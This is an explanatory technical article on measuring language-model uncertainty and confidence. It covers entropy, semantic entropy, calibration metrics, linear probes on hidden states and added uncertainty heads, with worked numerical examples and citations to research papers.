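# Reading Uncertainty and Confidence from Transformer Internals with Probes and Added Heads

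## What is being measured when we ask how sure a language model is?

A large language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to follow a given text. People use these models to answer questions, but wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to attach a number to each answer, so that a system can withhold a doubtful answer, look it up, or ask the user to clarify the question. Some methods compute that number from the model's output. Others compute it from the model's internal numbers, using either a probe (a small classifier trained on those numbers) or an added head (a larger trained module attached to the model). Neither changes the model itself.

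In this literature, "uncertainty" refers to several quantities, and a method that estimates one well can be useless for estimating another. Following a single question through a model helps show how these quantities differ.

### From a question to a probability

Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded" splitting into "en", "code" and "d". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model with public weights, each vector has 3,584 entries.

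The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from the current token and the ones before it: a head computes a weight for each of those tokens and takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. A feed-forward network then processes each token position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

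new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. Any information about how doubtful an answer is that later layers use must therefore pass through hidden states.

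At the last token before the answer, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The difference between the first two logits, the logit margin, is 1, so "Canberra" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Sydney", regardless of the logit for "Melbourne".

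Next-token entropy summarises how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 = 0.83

The entropy of a distribution over three tokens is zero if one token has all the probability, and ln 3, about 1.10, if all three are equally likely. After computing the probabilities, the model takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

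### Four quantities under one name

The entropy of 0.83 measures how spread out the probability is over the next token, and its formula doesn't take into account which city is Australia's capital. If the logits were 5 for "Sydney", 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Melbourne", "Sydney" would have a probability of 0.976 and the entropy would drop to 0.13, even though "Sydney" is the wrong answer.

Spread over tokens also mixes uncertainty about the answer with freedom in how to phrase it. Entropy computed over strings counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread. Spread over meanings is a second quantity, closer to what a user cares about, but it still measures whether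 the answers agree, not whether they are true. It detects what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, but misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception absorbed from the training data. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a very small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so the spread over meanings was low, although the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one question, but cases like it motivate looking for signs of uncertainty inside the model.

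A third quantity is missing knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more information could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data, and more knowledge would leave it where it is. The standard Bayesian treatment imagines many versions of the model, each with different but plausible weights θ, and splits the entropy of their pooled prediction y for an input x into two terms:

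H[y | x] = (average over θ of H[y | x, θ]) + I[y; θ | x]

The first term is the entropy that the versions have individually, and it counts as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which grows with disagreement among the versions and counts as epistemic. Suppose one version answers a yes-or-no question with all its probability on "yes" and another with all its probability on "no". The pooled prediction is an even split with an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, and all of it is epistemic because each version alone has an entropy of zero. If both versions give an even split, the pooled entropy is again 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric. Someone who had only one version from the first pair would compute zero entropy and miss the epistemic uncertainty entirely. Work with language models is usually close to this situation, because the networks have too many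 weights to approximate the range of plausible versions more than roughly.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the setting. Dobriban's example of epistemic uncertainty is a request to write a paragraph about an economist, because the system could ask which economist. His aleatoric example is an instruction to choose between A and B at random. But more training data would never reveal which economist the user had in mind, so a researcher who counted only training as a source of information could call both cases aleatoric. Dobriban remarks that aleatoric uncertainty is often a matter of what we choose not to predict. A claim to have separated the two kinds inside a model is clear only to the extent that it specifies what further information was available.

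Finally, confidence is an estimate of the probability that this particular answer is correct. Unlike entropy, which is a property of a distribution, confidence can be checked against an answer key. The result depends on the marking rule, since a rule that compares strings will reject "$0.10" where the key has "10 cents". Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 evaluate their scores against correctness, which means they are testing confidence, whatever they call it.

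### Where confidence could come from

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long argued over whether confidence comes from the same signal as the decision itself. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, state the alternatives precisely enough to simulate. In their setup, a person watches a stimulus that moves left or right. The movement produces a noisy internal signal, centred on −1 for left and +1 for right, and the person answers "right" whenever the signal is above zero.

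In the simplest first-order model, confidence is a transformation of that same signal. If the noise has a variance of 1, a signal of 0.05 produces the answer "right" with a confidence of 0.525, and a signal of −0.05 produces "left" with the same confidence. Confidence can fall to one half, where the system is completely unsure, but no lower, because a signal that favoured the other option would have produced the other answer. The system therefore cannot rate an answer it has just given as probably wrong.

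A second-order model adds another signal, correlated with the first but with its own noise, and combines it with the action to infer whether the action was correct. After a response of "right", a second signal that points strongly left pushes confidence below one half, which amounts to detecting an error. When the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one. It may not be possible to tell the two models apart from behaviour alone. Fleming and Daw show that both reproduce a familiar laboratory pattern, in which stronger stimuli raise confidence on correct trials and lower it on errors.

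*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. First-order confidence would be a readout of the token probabilities that selected the answer. Second-order confidence would be a separate evaluation of how well the finished answer fits the question. In the "Sydney" example above, a first-order readout has to rate "Sydney" above "Canberra" because that ordering produced the answer, but a second-order evaluation could rate "Sydney" lower.

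### Scores computed from the output

Anyone who reads confidence from hidden states has to compare the result with confidence scores computed from the model's output. Five such scores are the usual baselines, and they differ considerably in how much computation they require.

Maximum token probability takes the least computation of these measures because it requires none beyond generating the answer. For a one-token answer, it is the largest entry in the softmax, which is 0.665 in the first Canberra example. For a longer answer, it can be extended to the product of the token probabilities, but this shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.9 in this case. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some empirical success but has little theory behind it. The measure also requires access to token probabilities,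 which most deployed systems do not expose.

Average entropy is the mean next-token entropy over the answer. It too requires no extra runs of the model, but it needs the full distribution at every step, not just the probability of the chosen token. It also rises when the answer could be phrased in several ways, even if the content is not in doubt.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The model first generates an answer. A new prompt then presents the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Scoring an answer this way takes at least one more pass through the model. Some versions also show the model a batch of its own alternative answers, which improved its judgements in the paper's tests but requires generating those extra answers. Others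 put marked examples in the prompt, which requires an answer key.

Stated confidence can be measured from a model's text alone. Kumaran and colleagues use one prompt that asks the model to choose from ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and another that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. The method requires a short extra generation and works on any system that accepts a prompt. Its known weakness is that models tend to overstate their confidence.

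Semantic entropy takes the most computation of these measures. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question, then use a second language model to group answers that entail each other in both directions. They add up the answers' probabilities within each cluster to get a distribution over meanings, and the score is the entropy of that distribution. A simpler variant uses the share of answers in each cluster instead of their probabilities. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.61 nats. The method needs no answer key, and the counting variant needs no token probabilities, but each question requires generating ten answers and comparing them. The clustering can also go wrong. When some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged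 a correct answer as doubtful.

### Ranking and calibration

To compare such scores, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and check how well the scores match the marks. They commonly use three measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score.

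Here are six invented answers with two rival scores. The last column takes score A and changes its values without changing their order.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score A, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 2/3 | 0.78 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 1/3 | 0.76 |
| 3 | no | 0.96 | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 2/3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | no | 0.93 | 1/3 | 0.02 |
| 6 | no | 0.91 | 1/3 | 0.01 |
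| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| **ECE** | | 0.45 | 0 | 0.005 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A ranks the correct answer higher in every pair except the one where it puts answer 3 above answer 4, so its AUROC is 8/9. But it is badly calibrated. With bins one tenth wide, all six answers fall between 0.9 and 1, and their mean score is 0.95, but only half of them are correct, so the ECE is 0.45. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because two of the three answers it scores at two thirds are correct, as is one of the three it scores at one third. However, it ranks the correct answer higher in only four of the nine pairs and ties four more. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 6/9.

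The Brier score penalizes both failings and is better for B than for A, but the rescaled version of A scores better than either. Rescaling can fix a score that ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated, whereas no order-preserving rescaling can make B separate answer 2 from answers 5 and 6. The rescaling in the table has an unfair advantage because it uses the marks of the same answers it is tested on. In practice, the rescaling has to be fitted on a separate set of marked answers, and it corrects the calibration less exactly. It can still work. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that adjusting a single parameter, the temperature that divides all the logits, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

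An entropy of 0.61 is not a probability. Entropies can be scored by AUROC (with the sign reversed), but they have no calibration error until someone fits a map from entropies to probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore judge semantic entropy by how well it ranks answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, it reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy computed over wordings. Those answers were full sentences, which can be rephrased in many ways, so the advantage may well be smaller for one-word answers.

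Among real scores, too, better calibration can come with worse ranking. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, for its confidence on trivia questions. The ten-phrase scale gave an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, while the 0-to-100 scale gave 0.16 and 0.73, which is slightly worse calibration and slightly better ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B, answering on the ten-phrase scale, had the best calibration of the three results, at 0.06, and the worst ranking, at 0.65. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that putting more marked examples in the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration. Yet of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, so their results don't show whether a score of 0.8 means being right four times in five.

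## How does a linear probe turn a hidden state into a confidence score?

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known outcomes, such as answers they have marked right or wrong. The arithmetic is nearly the same in every paper, but papers differ in which hidden state they use and what they train the probe to predict. Whether the score is a measure of confidence depends on what the probe was trained to predict.

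### The recipe

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, follows a typical procedure with five open-weight models:

1. Have the model answer 1,800 questions from a dataset, always taking the most probable next token, so that each question has one fixed answer.
2. Compare each answer with the answer key and record a label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. Run the text through the frozen model and store the hidden state at one chosen token, for every eighth layer.
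4. Set aside 40% of the questions for testing and a tenth of the rest for choosing a layer.
5. For each stored layer, fit a logistic regression on the remaining 972 questions.
6. Keep the layer whose probe has the lowest calibration error on the questions reserved for that choice, and evaluate it once on the test questions.

The logistic regression has the form

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

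Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If the sum w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5. A sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for each correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one.

The held-out questions matter because a probe has so many weights. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, and with fewer training examples than that, some choice of w will almost always separate the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kale first compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers, keeping the directions along which the states vary most, and standard software adds a penalty on large weights. With 600 training examples on factual questions, small neural networks, which are more flexible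 probes, had a calibration error of 0.33 to 0.40, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for logistic regression. Even a good result on held-out questions doesn't show how much the probe learned to do the task itself rather than read information already in the hidden state. Researchers examine this with control tasks.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A difference-of-means probe uses a simpler way to choose the weights. Its w is the average hidden state of the correct answers minus the average hidden state of the wrong answers, and b is set so that the midpoint between the two averages gets a score of 0.

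Suppose hidden states have only two entries and we have six marked answers. The hidden states average (3, 2) for the correct answers and (1, 2) for the wrong ones, so w = (2, 0). The midpoint is (2, 2), which gives b = −4. The table compares this probe with one that uses w = (1, −1) and b = 0.

| Hidden state | Correct? | Difference of means: sum | p | w = (1, −1): sum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
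| (1, 0) | yes | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (3, 2) | yes | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (5, 4) | yes | 6 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 0) | no | −6 | 0.002 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 2) | no | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (3, 4) | no | 2 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.27 |

The difference-of-means probe scores one correct answer at 0.12 and one wrong answer at 0.88, and its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. It gives the second entry of the hidden state no weight because that entry averages 2 in both groups. Within each group, however, the two entries rise and fall together, so subtracting the second from the first removes variation unrelated to correctness. Logistic regression with a light penalty on the weights comes close to the direction (1, −1), which ranks all three correct answers above all three wrong ones. Without the penalty, training would keep enlarging the weights and push every score towards 0 or 1. For a new answer at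 (2, 3), the difference-of-means probe gives 0.5 and logistic regression gives 0.27.

The example also shows why the weights are hard to interpret. The second entry gets as large a weight as the first, although on its own it is a poor predictor of which answers are correct.

When hidden states have thousands of entries and there are about a thousand examples, estimates of how the entries vary together become unreliable. The difference of means avoids these estimates because it needs only two averages. But its scale is arbitrary, since doubling w and b would change the probabilities without changing the ranking, so the scores need rescaling.

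### Before the answer or after it

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, stored hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and at the last token of its answer. The hidden state at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt, so a probe there gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. It can estimate how often the model will get the question right, but it cannot rate the answer "Canberra" above "Sydney". The hidden state at the last answer token also reflects what the model wrote. A probe at the earlier position needs only one pass over the prompt, which makes it attractive for deciding whether to answer.

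### One layer or several

The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compared five layers in each of two 32-layer models. Their classifiers best distinguished true statements from false ones at layer 20 in OPT-6.7b (71% accuracy) and layer 16 in Llama 2 7B (83%). Accuracy at the last layer was 64% and 71%, respectively. They reasoned that the last layer mostly works to produce the next token and that layers near the input extract lower-level information. Kale likewise found the lowest calibration errors around layers 16 to 24. The best layer can also depend on the measure. When Qwen3-14B was probed after answering logic questions, layer 16 had a lower calibration error than layer 32 (0.17 versus 0.24), but layer 32 had a slightly higher AUROC (0.80 versus 0.78).

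A probe can also combine layers. The most general linear version joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, which requires 100,352 weights for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. A learned mix requires only 3,612 because it uses one w for all layers and one extra weight per layer, but it assumes that the same direction has the same meaning in every layer.

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, gave each layer equal weight instead of learning the weights. They asked the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9, applied the model's own output matrix to the hidden states of the last several layers, and averaged the resulting logits. The score is the mean rating under the softmax of those averages. On trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, the calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.155 for the best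 alternative they tested, but AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.615. These results don't show whether learning the weights would help.

### Cross-entropy or Brier loss

The probe can be fitted by minimising the Brier score, the squared difference between its confidence and the 0 or 1 label, instead of cross-entropy. On average, both losses are lowest when the probe gives the true probability, but they penalise confident errors differently. If a probe gives a wrong answer a confidence of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 2.30 and the Brier loss is 0.81. At 0.99, the losses are 4.61 and 0.98. The Brier loss cannot exceed 1, so a few mislabelled or unusual examples have less influence on the fit.

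*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to train probes on models that act as judges. Such a model reads a question and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning and picks the better answer. The probe uses the last token's hidden state in a middle layer to predict whether the verdict is right. After training on 4,000 verdicts, the probe for a Llama 70B judge had a calibration error of 0.025 on new comparisons with a known correct answer. The error was 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence and 0.202 for the share of votes among ten sampled verdicts. The judge was prompted to mention any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe may partly be picking up on hedging in the text.

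With the same judge, a probe trained with cross-entropy had a calibration error of 0.150 on this kind of comparison, while one trained with the Brier loss had an error of 0.037. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that neither probe had trained on, the cross-entropy probe did better, with an error of 0.065 against 0.120. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the Brier probe's weaker result to its caution. It was probably cautious because a probe learns the success rate of its training data, and the judge was right in 60% to 75% of cases on the kinds of comparison used for training, but in 89% on RewardBench.

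Part of the difference may also come from how the probe's raw sum is turned into a score, rather than from the loss. The paper describes one rule, which is to clip the sum to between 0 and 1. Under the Brier loss, the raw sum is already an estimate of the probability. Under cross-entropy, a raw sum of 1 stands for a probability of 0.73, but clipping would report it as 1. If both kinds of probe were clipped, the cross-entropy probes look worse than they are.

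On JudgeBench, another benchmark outside the training data, the Llama 70B probe was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.077, but its scores were not very useful for ranking, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

### The label decides what the score means

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" whenever a user asks for the capital of Australia. A good correctness probe should give that answer a low score, while a good semantic entropy probe should report little uncertainty because the answers all agree. Both probes could use the same hidden state, and only their training labels would differ.

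Researchers first tried to read truth, as distinct from confidence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did so without any labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and stored a hidden state for each. From every "Yes" state they subtracted the average "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", to remove the trace of the word itself. Their probe then assigned the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimised

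[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and two values of 0.9 give 1.45. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted outputs and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered examples in front of the questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

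However, swapping the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same loss of 0.01, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Any other property that cleanly distinguishes the two statements would also give a low loss. Azaria and Mitchell objected that the method needs two versions of each statement and training data on the same topic. Kossen and colleagues later noted that other researchers had questioned the method's validity.

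Azaria and Mitchell went back to using labels, compiling 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They made most of these by filling in a fact from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") or swapping in a value from another row. They trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which produced the accuracies of 71% and 83% above. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, accuracy was only 64% at the best layer, and the network classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using some of those sentences, increased accuracy to 71%.

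This classifier does not directly measure confidence, because a statement can be true while the model is unsure of it. Its developers acknowledged that detecting whether the model is sure might be more useful. Later papers, including *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), test the limits of such readouts.

Probes like Kale's, trained on labels that mark the model's own answers right or wrong, estimate confidence in the strict sense. Labeling requires an answer key, and any errors in the labels can carry over to the probe. The labels also apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model may get different questions right. Radharapu and colleagues warn that retraining a judge may require retraining its probe. A single label is too coarse for long texts, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in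 Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to flag individual invented entities.

Kossen and colleagues trained their probe without an answer key by using semantic entropy as the label. For each question, they stored a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. To divide the questions into "low" and "high" entropy groups, they chose the cut-off that minimized the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's mean. For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.30, a cut-off between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.29, whereas the other two possible splits give 2.00 and 1.45. Logistic regression then predicts the label from one hidden state, so a deployed system needs no repeated sampling.

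They justify this label by arguing that hidden states should encode semantic entropy more readily than correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Their probes predicted errors on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but less well than sampling the answers did.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts the method to code by grouping sampled programs according to how they behave. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares the method with semantic entropy computed from samples on two question-answering datasets, where the sampled version scored better on all four measures. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, includes a "Semantic Entropy Probe" but fits it to labels of correct and hallucinated answers. That makes it a correctness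 probe, so its results are not evidence about semantic entropy.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate epistemic uncertainty, where the model lacks knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, where the text allows many continuations. For example, "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, but "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation. Where LLaMA 7B had a next-token entropy between 2 and 3, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the entropy of the larger LLaMA 65B was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3. Without this narrow range, the two models' entropies would rise and fall together, and a probe could succeed just by estimating the small model's entropy. A linear probe on the small model reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best cut-off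 on that model's own entropy.

This task left out the intermediate cases. Including them, with the dividing line at 1 bit, lowered accuracy from 85% to about 75%. The label also classes uncertainty as aleatoric when both models lack the relevant knowledge, and it counts the larger model's confidence even when that model is wrong. The probe therefore predicts whether a particular larger model would be confident.

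Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that does not need the larger model. They placed the prompt and a candidate next token earlier in the context, repeated the prompt, and measured how far the small model's entropy fell. They expected a model that lacked the relevant knowledge to copy the hint. This method gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 with LLaMA models but was close to guessing with Pythia, another model family. They called the work preliminary and left performance on ordinary, unbalanced text to future research.

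### Training an early probe on a later one

Kale examines whether a probe that reads a hidden state before the answer can learn from one that reads a hidden state after it. Before answering, the model is prompted to estimate, without attempting the problem, its chance of solving it. After answering, it is prompted to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. The hidden states come from the last token of each prompt, so even the earlier one follows a request for self-assessment. A probe on the bare question might behave differently.

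The method first trains a probe on the later hidden states, using answers labelled right or wrong. That probe gives every training answer a score t between 0 and 1. A linear regression with a penalty on large weights then learns to predict t from the earlier hidden state by minimising the sum of (prediction − t)². The later probe is needed only during training. Its scores can carry more information than the labels because it might give two correct answers 0.95 and 0.55, although both have the label 1.

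These are the AUROCs, averaged over five models:

| Domain | Early probe, trained on labels | Early probe, trained on later scores | Later probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Calibration also improved, with errors of 0.161, 0.133 and 0.104 on factual recall, in the same order. Waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, so an early probe that achieves part of the improvement could be worthwhile. By the averages in the table, the early probe closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap in AUROC. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which may come from averaging percentages across models or datasets.

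The gain from training on later scores depends on the kind of regression. In a separate comparison on factual recall, an early probe trained directly on labels had a calibration error of 0.156. Training on later scores instead lowered the error to 0.121 with the penalised linear regression but raised it to 0.183 with logistic regression.

Kale also reports that the method needs few examples. With only 25, an early probe trained on the later probe's scores beat one trained directly on labels. But the later probe had itself been trained on the full set of marked answers, so the early probe that learned from its scores indirectly used more labelled data. The advantage carried over to new datasets within a domain but was inconsistent across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

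## What do added heads measure that a linear probe does not?

A linear probe usually works from one hidden state, while an added head can compare several tokens or use internal quantities other than hidden states. But researchers train most heads on the same kind of label as correctness probes, so both estimate the chance that an answer is right. The main exception is evidential heads, which output a distribution over probabilities meant to show how much support a prediction has.

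### A value head trained with the rest of the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) to judge a finished answer. They also trained a value head to estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which requires no answer. The value head is an extra output that produces one logit at the last token of the question.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" made the labels by sampling 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as not known. Cross-entropy for that question is lowest when P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, is 2/3. The head therefore learns to predict how often the model's sampled answers are correct, which isn't always the same as whether the model knows the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite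 number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers at random and be right about three times in four without knowing which ones are composite.

Because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, P(IK) differs from a readout of a frozen model. Training could have added the information the head reads to the hidden states, so the AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions doesn't show that the original hidden states carried it. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers, so anyone who wants the original answers together with these scores has to run two copies of the model.

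They also examined whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is. They took two models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data, and fine-tuned copies of each to predict which questions A would get right and which B would. The AUROCs were:

| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting A's success | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Predicting B's success | 0.846 | 0.872 |

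Starting from the model being predicted helped with model B but not with model A. Even the worst combination reached 0.846, so most of the performance may come from how hard the questions are in general. But P(IK) also depends on the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

### Heads that score individual claims

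Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, kept the model frozen and trained heads to find false claims within long answers. A biography might be right about a singer's birthplace and wrong about her 20 Grammy Awards, so a single score for the whole text would be of little use. Their uncertainty quantification head works as follows:

1. For each generated token, collect the weights that the model's attention heads give to the few tokens before it, and the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
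2. Compress these numbers into a shorter vector with a small network.
3. Add a learned vector that marks whether the token belongs to the claim under examination.
4. Pass all the tokens through a small transformer encoder, which lets each token's vector take in information from the others.
5. Average the results over the claim's tokens and convert the average into a probability that the claim is false.

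A linear probe on one hidden state cannot in general reproduce an attention weight, because the weight depends on a product of vectors from two token positions, normalised over all the positions the model can attend to. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so each token's attention weights for two preceding tokens come to 2,048 numbers across all layers.

Shelmanov and colleagues had Mistral write 3,300 biographies and GPT-4o split them into 57,671 short claims. GPT-4o then reasoned through each claim in writing before labelling it supported, unsupported or unknown. The head is trained on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss as a logistic probe. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4o, and any systematic errors it makes affect both training and testing.

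The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the method flags. Random guessing scores a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of all claims that are unsupported, not 0.5.

| Method | Biographies | Mean of seven other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.15 |
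| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Claim conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Factoscope | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty quantification head | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Claim conditioned probability is an output score designed to ignore differences in wording. The four methods below it in the table were trained on the labelled biographies. Lookback Lens is a logistic regression on how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the generated text. Factoscope combines hidden states with the way token rankings change from layer to layer. The new head came first on every topic except landmarks, where Azaria and Mitchell's network scored 0.35 and the head scored 0.34.

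Much of the advantage comes from the inputs. On biographies reserved for validation, Shelmanov and colleagues' head design had a PR-AUC of 0.642 with attention weights and token probabilities, 0.582 with only hidden states, and 0.589 with all three. Versions that included hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas some versions with attention weights had not overfitted after ten. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states hold a lot of topic-specific information, which a head can memorise. The comparison therefore shows what a head can learn from about 58,000 claims, not what hidden states contain. Some developers still use hidden states alone, as Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues did for two Persian medical models in *Gaokerena* (2026).

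A head trained only on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B also worked in other languages. It reached 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for the best output scores. In Russian, the head and Lookback Lens, which is linear, both reached 0.58. This tie suggests that the signal in the attention weights, more than the encoder, carries over between languages.

### Scoring the conclusion of a chain of reasoning

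*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to answers that a model reaches in several written steps. Its head processes the hidden states of the whole response, marks the tokens of the conclusion, and compares the average state over those tokens with the average over the full text. It learns to predict whether the conclusion is correct. On four question-answering datasets with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ChainUQ's AUROC was 0.011 to 0.033 higher than that of an uncertainty quantification head.

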